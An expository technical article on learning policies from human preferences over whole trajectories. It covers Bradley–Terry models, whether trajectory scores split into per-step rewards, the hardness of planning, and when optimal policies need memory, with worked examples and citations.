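# Learning from preferences over whole trajectories: policies with memory, the hardness of optimal planning, corrupted data and reward hacking

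## Trajectories, preferences and policies

Reinforcement learning trains a system to act over many steps. In the standard form, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a training algorithm searches for behaviour with a high total reward. Writing that function is hard for tasks such as folding a towel or repairing a program, where people recognise good work more easily than they define it. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead uses comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. Often the judge compares complete episodes, from the first observation to the last action, without rating individual steps.

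*RoboArena* (2025) describes one such procedure for robots. An evaluator requests two control programs from a central server without learning which programs they are. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction in plain language, and runs the programs one after the other, each until the robot finishes or time runs out. The evaluator then records which run was better, by whatever standard seems right, and adds a progress score from 0 to 100 and a written reason. If one robot dropped a cup and picked it up again, the preference label does not show whether the drop determined the evaluator's choice. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), where evaluators compared videos of simulated robots, the labels became more accurate when evaluators had to justify them in writing.

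The same arrangement is possible with software agents. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) introduces an arena in which a judge replays two complete attempts at a desktop task and then picks one, declares a tie, rejects both or abstains.

Whole-run judgments are useful partly because most runs fail. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,699 blind comparisons of robot runs at 124 sites, and no system completed more than 13% of its tasks in any category of manipulation. Recording only success or failure would leave most of these pairs tied. But when general-purpose AI models were compared with specialised robot models, evaluators gave the two runs different progress scores in 659 of 901 comparisons.

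These arenas rank finished systems, but comparisons can also be used in training. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, compared whole transcripts of a software agent in pairs, turned the results into scores and used the scores to train the agent. The agent's own model judged the pairs, comparing only attempts with the same test result. On a benchmark of real software repairs, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 34.7%, against 32.1% when trained on test results alone. Repeated evaluations varied by about one point.

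### The decision process

The usual model of an episode is a finite-horizon Markov decision process. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a horizon H (the number of steps), a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities pₕ(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s at step h. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current step, state and action. A trajectory is the sequence τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H).

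A per-step reward rₕ(s, a) is a number for one action in one state at one step. A trajectory score u(τ) is a number for the whole sequence; papers also call it a utility or a trajectory-level reward. The score is additive if per-step rewards exist such that, for every trajectory,

u(τ) = r₁(s₁, a₁) + r₂(s₂, a₂) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H).

Most scores are not additive. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there can be 40²⁰ (about 10³²) trajectories, and a general score can assign each its own value. An additive score is determined by only 10 × 4 × 20 = 800 numbers, one for each combination of state, action and step.

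A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the step number, so it may choose differently in the same state at step 3 and at step 19. *Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2022) calls such a policy non-stationary. A history-dependent, or non-Markovian, policy may also depend on every earlier state and action in the episode.

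History-dependent policies far outnumber Markov policies even in small problems. With 2 states, 2 actions and 3 steps, a deterministic Markov policy makes 6 choices, one for each state and step, so there are 2⁶ = 64 such policies. A deterministic history-dependent policy makes a choice for each of 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 possible histories, so there are 2⁴², more than four trillion. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, call the number of history-dependent policies in the general case "super exponential".

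Chance affects which trajectory a policy produces, so the aim is a high average value of u(τ). If d(τ) is the probability that policy π produces trajectory τ, the value of the policy is J(π) = Σ d(τ) · u(τ), summed over all trajectories. An optimal policy has the highest value among all policies, including those with memory.

### From scores to preferences

The judge never states u(τ). To connect the hidden score with the recorded choices, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring τ₁ to τ₂ is

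P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(τ₁) − u(τ₂)])).

Suppose one robot run has a score of 2 and another a score of 1. For this difference of 1, the model predicts that judges pick the higher-scoring run with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. The probability is about 0.95 for a difference of 3, and 0.5 when the scores are equal. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, so comparisons can determine the scores only up to an added constant.

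The link function turns a difference into a probability. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve, but other curves are possible. The basic Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow for ties, so Nguyen and colleagues used an extension that does when they fitted a model of this kind to their comparisons.

A ranking of trajectories, without the probabilities, is not enough to determine which policy is better. *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, by Drago, Mussi and Metelli, gives a small example with three trajectories ranked from best to worst. One policy produces the best and the middle trajectory half the time each. Another produces the best 80% of the time and the worst 20%. If the trajectories score 4, 2 and 0, the riskier policy has the higher expected score, 3.2 against 3. Lowering the worst score to −2 leaves the ranking unchanged but reduces the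 riskier policy's expected score to 2.8, below the other policy's 3.

So the size of the gaps between scores matters, and under Bradley–Terry it can be estimated from the judge's inconsistency. A pair on which the judge's choices split 55 to 45 is closer in score than one on which they split 95 to 5. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove that if the judge always picks the trajectory with the higher score, the comparisons can leave the optimal policy undetermined.

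### Backward induction for additive scores

When the score is additive, a simple procedure finds an optimal policy, and that policy is Markov. Backward induction, also known as value iteration, starts at the end of the episode. No reward remains after step H, so set V_{H+1}(s) = 0 for every state. Then, for h = H, H − 1, …, 1, compute

Vₕ(s) = max over a of [ rₕ(s, a) + Σ pₕ(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₊₁(s′) ],

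where the sum runs over next states s′, and write down the action that attains the maximum.

In an invented two-step task, a robot arm starts with a cup on the table. At the last step, the best available reward is 4 if the arm holds the cup and 1 if it does not. At the first step, a quick grasp earns 1 immediately and succeeds half the time, for an expected total of 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. A slow grasp earns nothing immediately but succeeds nine times in ten, for an expected total of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. The procedure picks the slow grasp, although its immediate reward is lower.

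The finished table holds one action for each state and step, which is exactly a Markov policy. Could a policy with memory do better? Krishnamurthy's lecture notes contain a short proof that it could not. The claim is that any policy, with or without memory, expects to collect at most E[Vₕ(sₕ)] from step h onwards, where the average runs over the states that this policy reaches at step h. At step H + 1 both sides are zero. Now assume the claim for step h + 1 and go back one step:

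1. Split the remaining reward, E[rₕ + rₕ₊₁ + … + r_H], into E[rₕ] plus E[rₕ₊₁ + … + r_H].
2. By the assumption, the second part is at most E[Vₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁)].
3. Because transitions are Markov, the average of Vₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) after a given history depends only on sₕ and aₕ. The bound becomes E[ rₕ(sₕ, aₕ) + Σ pₕ(s′ | sₕ, aₕ) · Vₕ₊₁(s′) ].
4. The best action in state sₕ does at least as well as the action taken, so the bound is at most E[Vₕ(sₕ)].

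At h = 1 the limit is E[V₁(s₁)], which depends only on the starting distribution. The policy in the table attains this limit. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) includes a machine-checked version of the finite-horizon result.

Line 1 is the step that uses additivity. By step h the sum of the earlier rewards is fixed, and it doesn't affect how much later rewards contribute to the total. A general score u(τ) can't be split this way. The best action at step h must maximise the average of u over complete trajectories that begin with the actual past, and a different past may require a different action. For example, a robot that must visit every room has to know which rooms it has already seen. Line 3 depends only on the transitions, so it holds for any score.

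The computation is also fast. Singla (2022), in *Markov Decision Process*, counts H · |S| table entries, each requiring |S| · |A| operations, so the running time grows as H · |S|² · |A|. For the process with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that is 8,000 operations, while there are up to 10³² trajectories.

The time is polynomial in H itself, not in the number of digits of H. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* that the planning problem needs exponential time in the worst case if the input gives H in binary. This seldom matters for agents because their episodes are short. Wu and colleagues, for example, stop theirs after 50 steps.

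The size of the state space S matters more. In *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025), the state of a coding agent contains the whole interaction so far, so every policy is Markov by definition. But the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of turns, which makes a table over all of them infeasible.

### What "hard" means

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. It is PSPACE-hard if such an algorithm would yield one for every problem that a computer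 can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

PSPACE contains NP, so PSPACE-hardness is a stronger result than NP-hardness. Both rule out a polynomial-time algorithm only if a conjecture holds, the more familiar being that P and NP differ. Results about planning are usually conditional in this way. In the setting of *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025), for instance, no polynomial-time algorithm computes a near-optimal policy unless P = NP. Such a worst-case theorem rules out a fast algorithm that works on every input, but a particular robot or coding task may still be easy.

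### Memory, computing time and comparisons

Training on whole-trajectory preferences can be expensive in three ways, and a saving in one need not bring a saving in another.

A policy's memory is the information it must carry while it acts. Haskell (2026) points out in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* that the relevant state may be the entire history even when the physical state is Markov. Storing an arbitrary history-dependent policy as a table can take space exponential in the horizon, according to *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026).

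Even when the score is known and the optimal policy needs no memory, finding that policy can take prohibitively long. Suppose that actions have deterministic outcomes and the starting state is fixed. Then some single sequence of H actions is optimal, and a Markov policy can play it by choosing each action according to the step number. But for the class of scores in the same paper, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a constant fraction of the best score for a single agent in this deterministic setting.

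The number of comparisons determines how much time judges must spend. Each comparison yields one bit and, as *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) stresses, doesn't directly show which step led to the judge's preference. Nguyen and colleagues collected about 139 comparisons a day for 41 days, employing up to 30 full-time robot operators.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) bounds how far a policy learned from recorded data falls short of the optimal policy when the target is additive. With one numerical label on each of n trajectories of length H, the shortfall is of order H² · √(C/n), where C is larger when the data cover the optimal policy's behaviour less well. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this order. If C stays the same, an episode twice as long needs sixteen times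 as many trajectories for the same guarantee. Preference labels keep the same dependence on H and C, with different constants.

An algorithm that needs few comparisons may still need a lot of computation. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* describes earlier preference-based algorithms as computationally intractable even for small state spaces. Comparisons are also different from runs of the robot or program, and Wang and colleagues count the two separately. Their method lets an agent practise many times between questions to the judge.

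Anyone who trains a policy from such preferences has to settle several questions in a largely fixed order. The first step is to fit a score to the comparisons and test whether it splits into per-step scores. If it does, backward induction applies wherever the state space is small enough. If it does not, the next step is to decide what the policy must remember, and then whether an optimal policy is feasible to compute or the problem needs a different form. Cyclic preferences fit no single score, so they require another definition of the best policy. These questions have to be settled before asking how many comparisons the learner needs, how many of them may be corrupt, and how to detect when the policy is improving on the learned score but getting worse on the one that people wanted.

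## Turning comparisons into a score and testing whether it splits into steps

A judge's comparisons rank trajectories. Drago and colleagues study how to turn this ranking into a trajectory score, and the score into per-step rewards, without assuming Bradley–Terry or any other model of the judge's errors. Turning the ranking into a score requires adding the sizes of the gaps between scores, which the ranking doesn't contain, and splitting the score into per-step rewards can lose part of it.

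Suppose first that the judge can rank all N trajectories. A score is compatible with this ranking if a higher-ranked trajectory always has a higher score. We can construct one by giving the worst trajectory 0, the next 1, and so on up to N − 1. But infinitely many other scores are compatible, and they can rank policies differently. In the earlier example with three trajectories, lowering the worst score reversed the order of the two policies.

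### Comparing policies without choosing a score

Some pairs of policies have the same ordering under every compatible score. Drago and colleagues say that policy π dominates policy π′ if its expected score is at least as high for every compatible score. There are infinitely many such scores, but dominance can be checked without trying them all. If the trajectories are listed from best to worst, π dominates π′ exactly when, for every n, π gives the best n trajectories at least as much total probability as π′ does.

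A rearrangement of the sum shows why. Let Dₙ be the running total of π minus that of π′ after n trajectories, and let u₁ > u₂ > … > u_N be the scores. Then

J(π) − J(π′) = D₁(u₁ − u₂) + D₂(u₂ − u₃) + … + D_{N−1}(u_{N−1} − u_N).

Every gap in brackets is positive, so if no Dₙ is negative, π is at least as good. If some Dₙ is negative, a compatible score can make its gap large enough to outweigh all the others, which makes π worse.

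In the three-trajectory example, the two policies have probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), so their running totals are (0.5, 1, 1) and (0.8, 0.8, 1). The second policy's total is higher after one trajectory but lower after two, so neither policy dominates the other. A policy with probabilities (0.8, 0.2, 0) would dominate both. Checking for dominance takes one pass through the list, so the running time is linear in N.

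Checking dominance is less simple when the judge has left some pairs unranked. A linear extension is a total ranking that keeps all of the judge's verdicts and fills in the missing ones. Drago and colleagues prove that π dominates π′ exactly when the running-total condition holds for every linear extension. There can be up to N! linear extensions, and Drago and colleagues found no polynomial-time check. They conjecture that the problem is computationally hard.

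If the input lists the trajectories one by one, the conjecture is false. A set of trajectories is upward-closed if it contains every trajectory that the judge ranks above any of its members. The first n entries of a linear extension always form such a set, and every such set is the beginning of some linear extension. So π dominates π′ exactly when it gives each upward-closed set at least as much probability as π′ does. There may be exponentially many of these sets, but finding the one on which π falls furthest behind is an instance of the closure problem in graph theory, which a single minimum-cut computation solves in time polynomial in N. But N can reach 10³² in a 20-step process, and the problem may still be hard when the order is given as a short formula.

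### Incomparable trajectories

Judges sometimes leave pairs of trajectories unranked. For example, a judge may decline to choose between a fast robot run that scratches the table and a slow, careful one. A single score cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Drago and colleagues therefore give each trajectory several scores. One trajectory ranks above another if it is at least as high on every score and higher on at least one. If the scores are speed and care, a trajectory with scores (3, 1) and one with scores (1, 3) are incomparable, since neither ranks above the other.

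Each score sorts the trajectories into a total order, and the judge's order consists of the rankings that all these total orders share. The smallest number of scores needed is therefore the smallest number of total orders that works, which is called the order dimension. Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that deciding whether an order's dimension is at most k is NP-hard when k is 3 or more, and Drago and colleagues show that the same holds for scores. The smallest number is also hard to approximate in the worst case. If a standard conjecture holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor N^(1−δ) of it, for any δ above zero.

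One fast method uses as many scores as the width of the order, which is the size of the largest set of trajectories in which no two can be compared. This can be far more than necessary. If a judge abstains on every pair among 100 trajectories, the width is 100, but two scores are enough, one for any ranking and one for its reverse.

### The tail-swap test

Once there is a score, the question is whether it is additive. Take two trajectories that are in the same state at the same step, and cut both at that point. Call the beginnings p and p′ and the tails q and q′. Now exchange the tails. The score passes the test if the sum of the two scores stays the same:

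u(p, q) + u(p′, q′) = u(p, q′) + u(p′, q).

An additive score always passes because the same per-step rewards appear on both sides. Conversely, a score that passes for every such pair is a sum of rewards for single transitions.

1. For every step h and state s, fix one reference tail that starts from s at step h.
2. Given a trajectory τ, let τ⁽ʰ⁾ be the trajectory that follows τ up to its state sₕ and then takes the reference tail. Let τ⁽ᴴ⁺¹⁾ be τ itself.
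3. Then u(τ) = u(τ⁽¹⁾) + Σ [u(τ⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾) − u(τ⁽ʰ⁾)], summed over h from 1 to H. The sum telescopes: every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus.
4. The trajectories τ⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾ and τ⁽ʰ⁾ have the same beginning up to sₕ and differ only in their tails. By the swap equation, the difference between their scores would be the same after any other beginning that reaches sₕ. It therefore depends only on h, sₕ, aₕ and sₕ₊₁, and can serve as the reward for that transition.
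5. The remaining term u(τ⁽¹⁾) depends only on the starting state, so it can go into the first reward.

These rewards may depend on the next state as well as on the state and action. Averaging each reward over the possible next states gives a reward rₕ(s, a) with the same expected total for every policy, so planning by backward induction works as before.

The score in this small example fails the test. An episode starts in state L or state R. Both lead to the same junction, where the agent chooses a or b. The scores are L-a = 1, R-b = 1, L-b = 0 and R-a = 0, so the right choice at the junction depends on the start. Swapping the tails of L-a and R-b gives L-b and R-a, and their total score drops from 2 to 0. The least-squares additive fit gives every trajectory 0.5, because the trajectories containing each of L, R, a and b average 0.5. The fitted rewards therefore make a and b equally good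 at the junction, although the right choice scores 1 and the wrong choice scores 0.

If a swap changes the sum by Δ, any additive score has a total squared error of at least Δ²/4 on those four trajectories and is off by at least |Δ|/4 on at least one of them. Here Δ is 2, and the fit of 0.5 meets both lower bounds exactly.

The test also works without access to the scores. Rearranged, the equation requires tail q to have the same advantage over tail q′ after either beginning. Under Bradley–Terry, that advantage is the log-odds that the judge picks q over q′. In the example, the judge would pick L-a over L-b 73% of the time but R-a over R-b only 27% of the time. A reversal like this rules out an additive score under any link function that increases with the score difference. A change in strength alone, such as from 73% to 62%, is weaker evidence because a wrong link function could also produce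 it.

The result depends on what counts as the state. If a coding agent's state is the whole interaction so far, two trajectories never share a state again after they diverge. There is then nothing to swap, so every score passes the test. The reward for the last step can be the whole score, because the state includes the history.

### Orders that no per-step reward fits

No additive score can reproduce even the order of the trajectories in the example with L and R. Ranking L-a above L-b requires a higher reward for a than for b at the junction, and ranking R-b above R-a requires the opposite. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar example with policies in a two-state loop. Two policies take the same action in both states, and two take a different action in each. No Markov reward can rank the second pair above the first,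 but a reward machine, a small automaton that keeps track of past events, can.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved the general point in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of trajectories. For each, they showed that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. Their rewards may not depend on the step number, so the rewards rₕ(s, a) used here, which can, could express some of the orderings they exclude. Letting the reward change from step to step would not help with L and R, because the conflict there arises within a single step.

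Some of the impossible tasks matter little for trajectory scores. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a counterexample in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. The policies produce the same trajectories, so a trajectory score cannot distinguish them either.

Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists. For an ordering of trajectories, each ranked pair gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming decides whether all the inequalities can hold at once. Several rewards used in parallel can express more than a single reward. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that they can single out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

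### Fitting per-step rewards anyway

When a score is not additive, one can still look for the nearest score that is. Drago and colleagues do so with a quadratic program, which minimises a squared error subject to linear constraints. Let B be a table of zeros and ones with a row for each trajectory and a column for each combination of step, state and action. A 1 marks a combination that occurs in the trajectory. If r is a list of per-step rewards, Br is the list of total rewards. The program chooses the score u and the rewards r together:

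minimise ‖u − Br‖², where the best trajectory scores 1, the worst scores 0, and each one scores at least ε more than the next in the ranking.

For a fixed u, this is an ordinary least-squares problem. Drago and colleagues write its solution as r = (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀu and state that BᵀB has an inverse if B includes all trajectories. The conference version, *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (2025), contains the same claim. The claim is wrong whenever H is 2 or more. Every trajectory has exactly one state–action pair at each step, so the columns for step 1 add up to a column of ones, and so do the columns for step 2. The columns of B are therefore linearly dependent, and BᵀB has no inverse.

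Adding 5 to every reward at step 1 and subtracting 5 from every reward at step 2 leaves every trajectory's total unchanged. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, at most 781 of the 800 columns of B are independent. A pseudo-inverse handles this by picking the smallest of the equally good reward lists. All of these lists give the same fitted totals Br and the same minimum error, which the paper calls η*, so the rest of the method still works.

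More generally, comparisons of clips do not determine a unique per-step reward, as *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. This ambiguity can change the optimal policy when episodes vary in length. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that adding a constant to every reward leaves all preferences between clips of equal length unchanged. If every episode has H steps, the optimal policy stays the same too. But if reaching the goal ends the episode, changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 makes an agent avoid the goal instead of hurrying to it.

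A more serious weakness is that u is itself a variable in the program, so the solution can use gaps between scores that are easy to fit but may differ from the judge's. In the earlier junction example, suppose the true scores are L-a = 6, L-b = 3, R-a = 2 and R-b = 1. They fail the tail-swap test, since 6 + 1 is not 3 + 2. Yet the additive scores 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 have the same order, so η* is zero. Now let L and R be equally likely starts. A policy that plays a after L and b after R has a true value of 3.5, and the policy that does the reverse has 2.5. Under the fitted scores, both policies have a value of 0.5. An error of zero therefore shows only that some additive score fits the order, not that the judge's own score is additive. Where choice frequencies reveal the gaps, it is safer to estimate u from them and then fit only r.

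Drago and colleagues bound the value lost to the approximation by 2√η for a single score, where η is the squared error summed over all trajectories, and by 2√(mη) for m scores. In the first L and R example, η is 1, so the bound is 2, which is too loose to be informative when scores lie between 0 and 1. Their proof also contains a tighter bound, twice the largest error on any one trajectory. In this example it equals 1, which is exactly the loss of a policy that always makes the wrong choice, and the fitted rewards do not distinguish that policy from the best one.

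The gap between the two bounds grows with the number of trajectories. With an error of 0.01 on each of a million trajectories, the published bound is 20, while the bound based on the largest error is 0.02. Minimising the largest error is a linear program, so one could optimise the tighter bound directly. Both programs have at least one constraint per trajectory, which limits them to short horizons or a sample of trajectories.

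### Are human judgements additive?

Whether this matters in practice depends on how people judge. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) model a judge with a hidden state that accumulates over the episode. The hidden state might stand for a fact about the world that the recorded state omits, or for the judge's mood. They trained networks to predict total scores on five simulated tasks. In one, an agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already picked up a key, but the recorded state holds only the agent's position. On this task, an additive model had a mean squared error of 7.76, while recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, had errors between 0.36 and 0.49.

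A program generated all of these labels, so the experiment shows what happens if judgement depends on history, but not whether it does. Two of the other tasks don't need memory in the sense used here, because their rewards change with time alone and could be expressed by a reward rₕ(s, a) that depends on the step number.

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) used human labels that they supplied themselves, making between 100 and 1,000 comparisons of short clips for each dataset. The standard model adds up rewards for single steps. In their model, each reward can also depend on everything earlier in the clip, and is weighted by an importance that depends on the whole clip. They then trained agents on the learned rewards and measured how well the agents did at the underlying task.

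| Group of tasks | Per-step reward | Recurrent network | Preference Transformer | Task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Locomotion | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot manipulation | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The large gain in the mazes is hard to attribute to history alone. The recurrent network also has access to history, but it did little better than the per-step model in the mazes and worse in manipulation. Preference Transformer also did well when a program produced the labels by adding up per-step rewards, so part of its advantage must come from something other than a better match to non-additive judges. Stronger evidence for the value of history comes from a simulated one-legged robot that learned double backflips from 300 comparisons. Counting rotations requires memory, and an agent with a per-step reward failed to learn the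 trick.

Knox and colleagues ran the most careful study of real judges. They recruited people online, taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, and removed those who had not understood it, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, where the regret of a step is the value lost by not taking the best action. On held-out preferences, the prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

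This result isn't evidence against additive scores, though it is sometimes used that way. Regret is a sum of per-step terms, V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where V* is the best value attainable from a state and Q* the best attainable after a given action. People in the study weren't adding up the game's rewards, but they could have been adding up something else. In a deterministic task, the regret of a clip equals the best value attainable from its start, minus the rewards collected, minus the best value still attainable at its end. Nothing remains to be gained at the end of a complete episode, so the regret and summed-reward models make identical predictions when comparing complete episodes with the same start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes asking for preferences between complete trajectories to reduce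 problems of this kind.

The results of two other studies have more than one possible explanation. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots. In some kinds of comparison, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. A per-step penalty for clumsy movement might explain this preference. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reports on 50 evaluators who gave live feedback in three games. Nearly identical stretches of play, at least 100 time steps apart, received very different feedback, which the paper presents as strong evidence of inconsistency. But the evaluators had seen different things before each stretch, so evaluators who consistently took earlier play into account could have produced the same data.

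None of these designs held two tails fixed and varied only the beginning, as the tail-swap test requires. The experiment is feasible in a simulator, which can restore a state exactly. Judges would compare tails q and q′ after beginning p, and the same two tails after beginning p′, always seeing complete episodes. A reversal as clear as the one with L and R would appear within a few dozen judgments. Telling 73% from 62% would take nearly 300 judgments of each pair, at the 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

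## Deciding what the policy must remember

A score that fails the tail-swap test may still have an optimal Markov policy. The scores L-a = 6, L-b = 3, R-a = 2 and R-b = 1 fail the test, but a is the better action after either start, so always playing a is optimal. When the aim is a high expected score, memory helps only if chance can bring the agent to the same state at the same step by routes that have no best action in common.

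### One junction, two pasts

The other example with L and R has such routes. At the junction, choosing a after L or b after R scores 1, and any other choice scores 0. Suppose the two starts are equally likely. A policy with memory can use the start to choose the matching action, so it always scores 1.

A Markov policy has only the junction and the step number to go on. If it plays a with probability p, it scores 1 with probability p after L and with probability 1 − p after R. Its value is

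½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. Randomising never helps a Markov policy in any other problem of this kind either, as Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) prove in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on scores with diminishing returns. An episode passes through each combination of state and step at most once, so the value is linear in the action probabilities there, and some single action does at least as well as any mixture.

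The loss from having no memory grows with the number of branches. Suppose k equally likely starts lead to one junction with k actions, and only action i is correct after start i. A policy with full memory scores 1. A Markov policy that plays action i with probability pᵢ scores (p₁ + … + p_k)/k = 1/k. With 100 branches, memory raises the value from 0.01 to 1.

Suppose the policy has partial memory and can carry one of m different notes to the junction. For each note, the policy's action probabilities add up to 1, so the probabilities of the correct actions over all k branches add up to at most m, and the value is at most m/k. One bit of memory allows two notes, which at best doubles the Markov value. A perfect score requires k notes, or log₂ k bits.

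These figures are for equally likely branches. If 99% of episodes start in L, a Markov policy that always plays action a scores 0.99, only 0.01 less than the best policy that remembers the start.

### Playing to win

Memory can also matter when the score is additive, if the aim is something other than a high expected score. Suppose an episode starts in one of two equally likely states, which earn −3 and +3, and both lead to the same third state. There the agent can stop, which adds nothing, or take a gamble that adds or subtracts 2 with equal chance. The gamble is fair, so every policy has an expected total of 0.

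Now let the agent compete against a rival whose runs always score 0. Under Bradley–Terry, the agent's chance of winning is then the logistic function of its total, which gives these values:

| Plan | Chance after −3 | Chance after +3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.500 |
| Always gamble | 0.138 | 0.862 | 0.500 |
| Gamble only when behind | 0.138 | 0.953 | 0.545 |
| Gamble only when ahead | 0.047 | 0.862 | 0.455 |

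The logistic curve is nearly flat at both ends. If an agent is 3 points behind, a successful gamble raises its chance from 0.047 to 0.269, and a failed one lowers it only to 0.007. If it is 3 points ahead, success raises its chance by 0.04 and failure lowers it by 0.22. The best plan therefore depends on the running total, which the third state doesn't include. A Markov policy has to gamble with the same probability in both situations. Always stopping and always gambling both give an overall chance of 0.5, so every mixture of them does too.

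In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) study a learner that receives a single label per episode, success or failure. The probability of success is a logistic function of a hidden score. They make the general point that the optimal policy may need memory even if the score is a sum over steps, because the logistic function is applied to the total.

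This differs from maximising the expected score because it takes the average after applying the logistic function, not before. Pacchiano and colleagues define the preference between two policies by applying the logistic function to the difference in their expected scores. The policy with the highest expected score is then also the most preferred, and it needs no memory if the score is additive. (They allow policies with memory because their scores need not be additive.) In the gambling example, this definition gives every policy exactly 0.5 against the rival. But the judge compares individual runs, so the policy that gambles only when behind would win 54.5% of the time. A designer who wants good work on average should maximise the expected score, but one who wants the highest win rate in an arena may need a policy that keeps track of the total.

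Taking the best of several attempts has a similar effect. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that make K attempts at a task and keep only the highest total, as is common when models write code. In a version of their example, a safe method yields a total of 0.5 with probability 0.8, a risky one yields 1 with probability 0.25, and the agent has two attempts. A policy that knows only which attempt it is on does best by trying each method once, for an expected 0.55. A policy with memory tries the safe method first, then switches to the risky one if the first attempt succeeded and repeats the safe one if it failed, for an expected 0.58. Poiani and colleagues prove that with many attempts, memory can increase the value by a factor of at least about 1.24.

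### Deterministic tasks need no memory

If actions have deterministic outcomes and every episode starts in the same state, a Markov policy can play the best sequence of actions step by step. Prajapat and colleagues state as a proposition that no policy with memory does better. This holds for any score, because a policy's value is the average score of the trajectories it produces, which cannot exceed the best trajectory's score.

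The policy must depend on the step number. Suppose a robot has time for two trips from a hall, each to the left or the right room, and scores 1 if it sees both rooms. If the policy ignores the step number, it scores 0 by always picking the same room, or scores 1 half the time by tossing a coin. A policy that uses the step number can go left on the first trip and right on the second, so it always scores 1.

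The fixed start matters as well. In the example with L and R, the start is random, although every action has a deterministic outcome. Similarly, a robot that must visit every room needs to record which rooms it has visited only if something unpredictable, such as a locked door, can disrupt its route.

Preferences over trajectories therefore do not always require memory. Memory adds nothing when transitions are deterministic, and it can add only a little when they are nearly so. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1, the start is fixed, and each action has a usual outcome that fails to occur with probability at most ε. There are H − 1 transitions, so under any policy the probability of at least one unusual outcome is at most ε(H − 1). In an episode without unusual outcomes, no policy can beat the best trajectory made up of usual outcomes, and a Markov policy can follow that trajectory. Unusual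 outcomes can change an episode's score by at most 1, so memory adds at most ε(H − 1) to the value. For a 20-step task in which one action in a thousand goes wrong, this bound is 0.019.

### The number of possible histories

If a policy needs memory, storing it as a table takes a lot of space. A history at step h consists of h states and h − 1 actions. With 2 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are 2¹⁰ × 2⁹ = 524,288 histories at the last step alone, while the whole table for a Markov policy has 2 × 10 = 20 entries. For the process with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are about 2.7 × 10³¹ histories at the last step, while a Markov policy's table has 200 entries.

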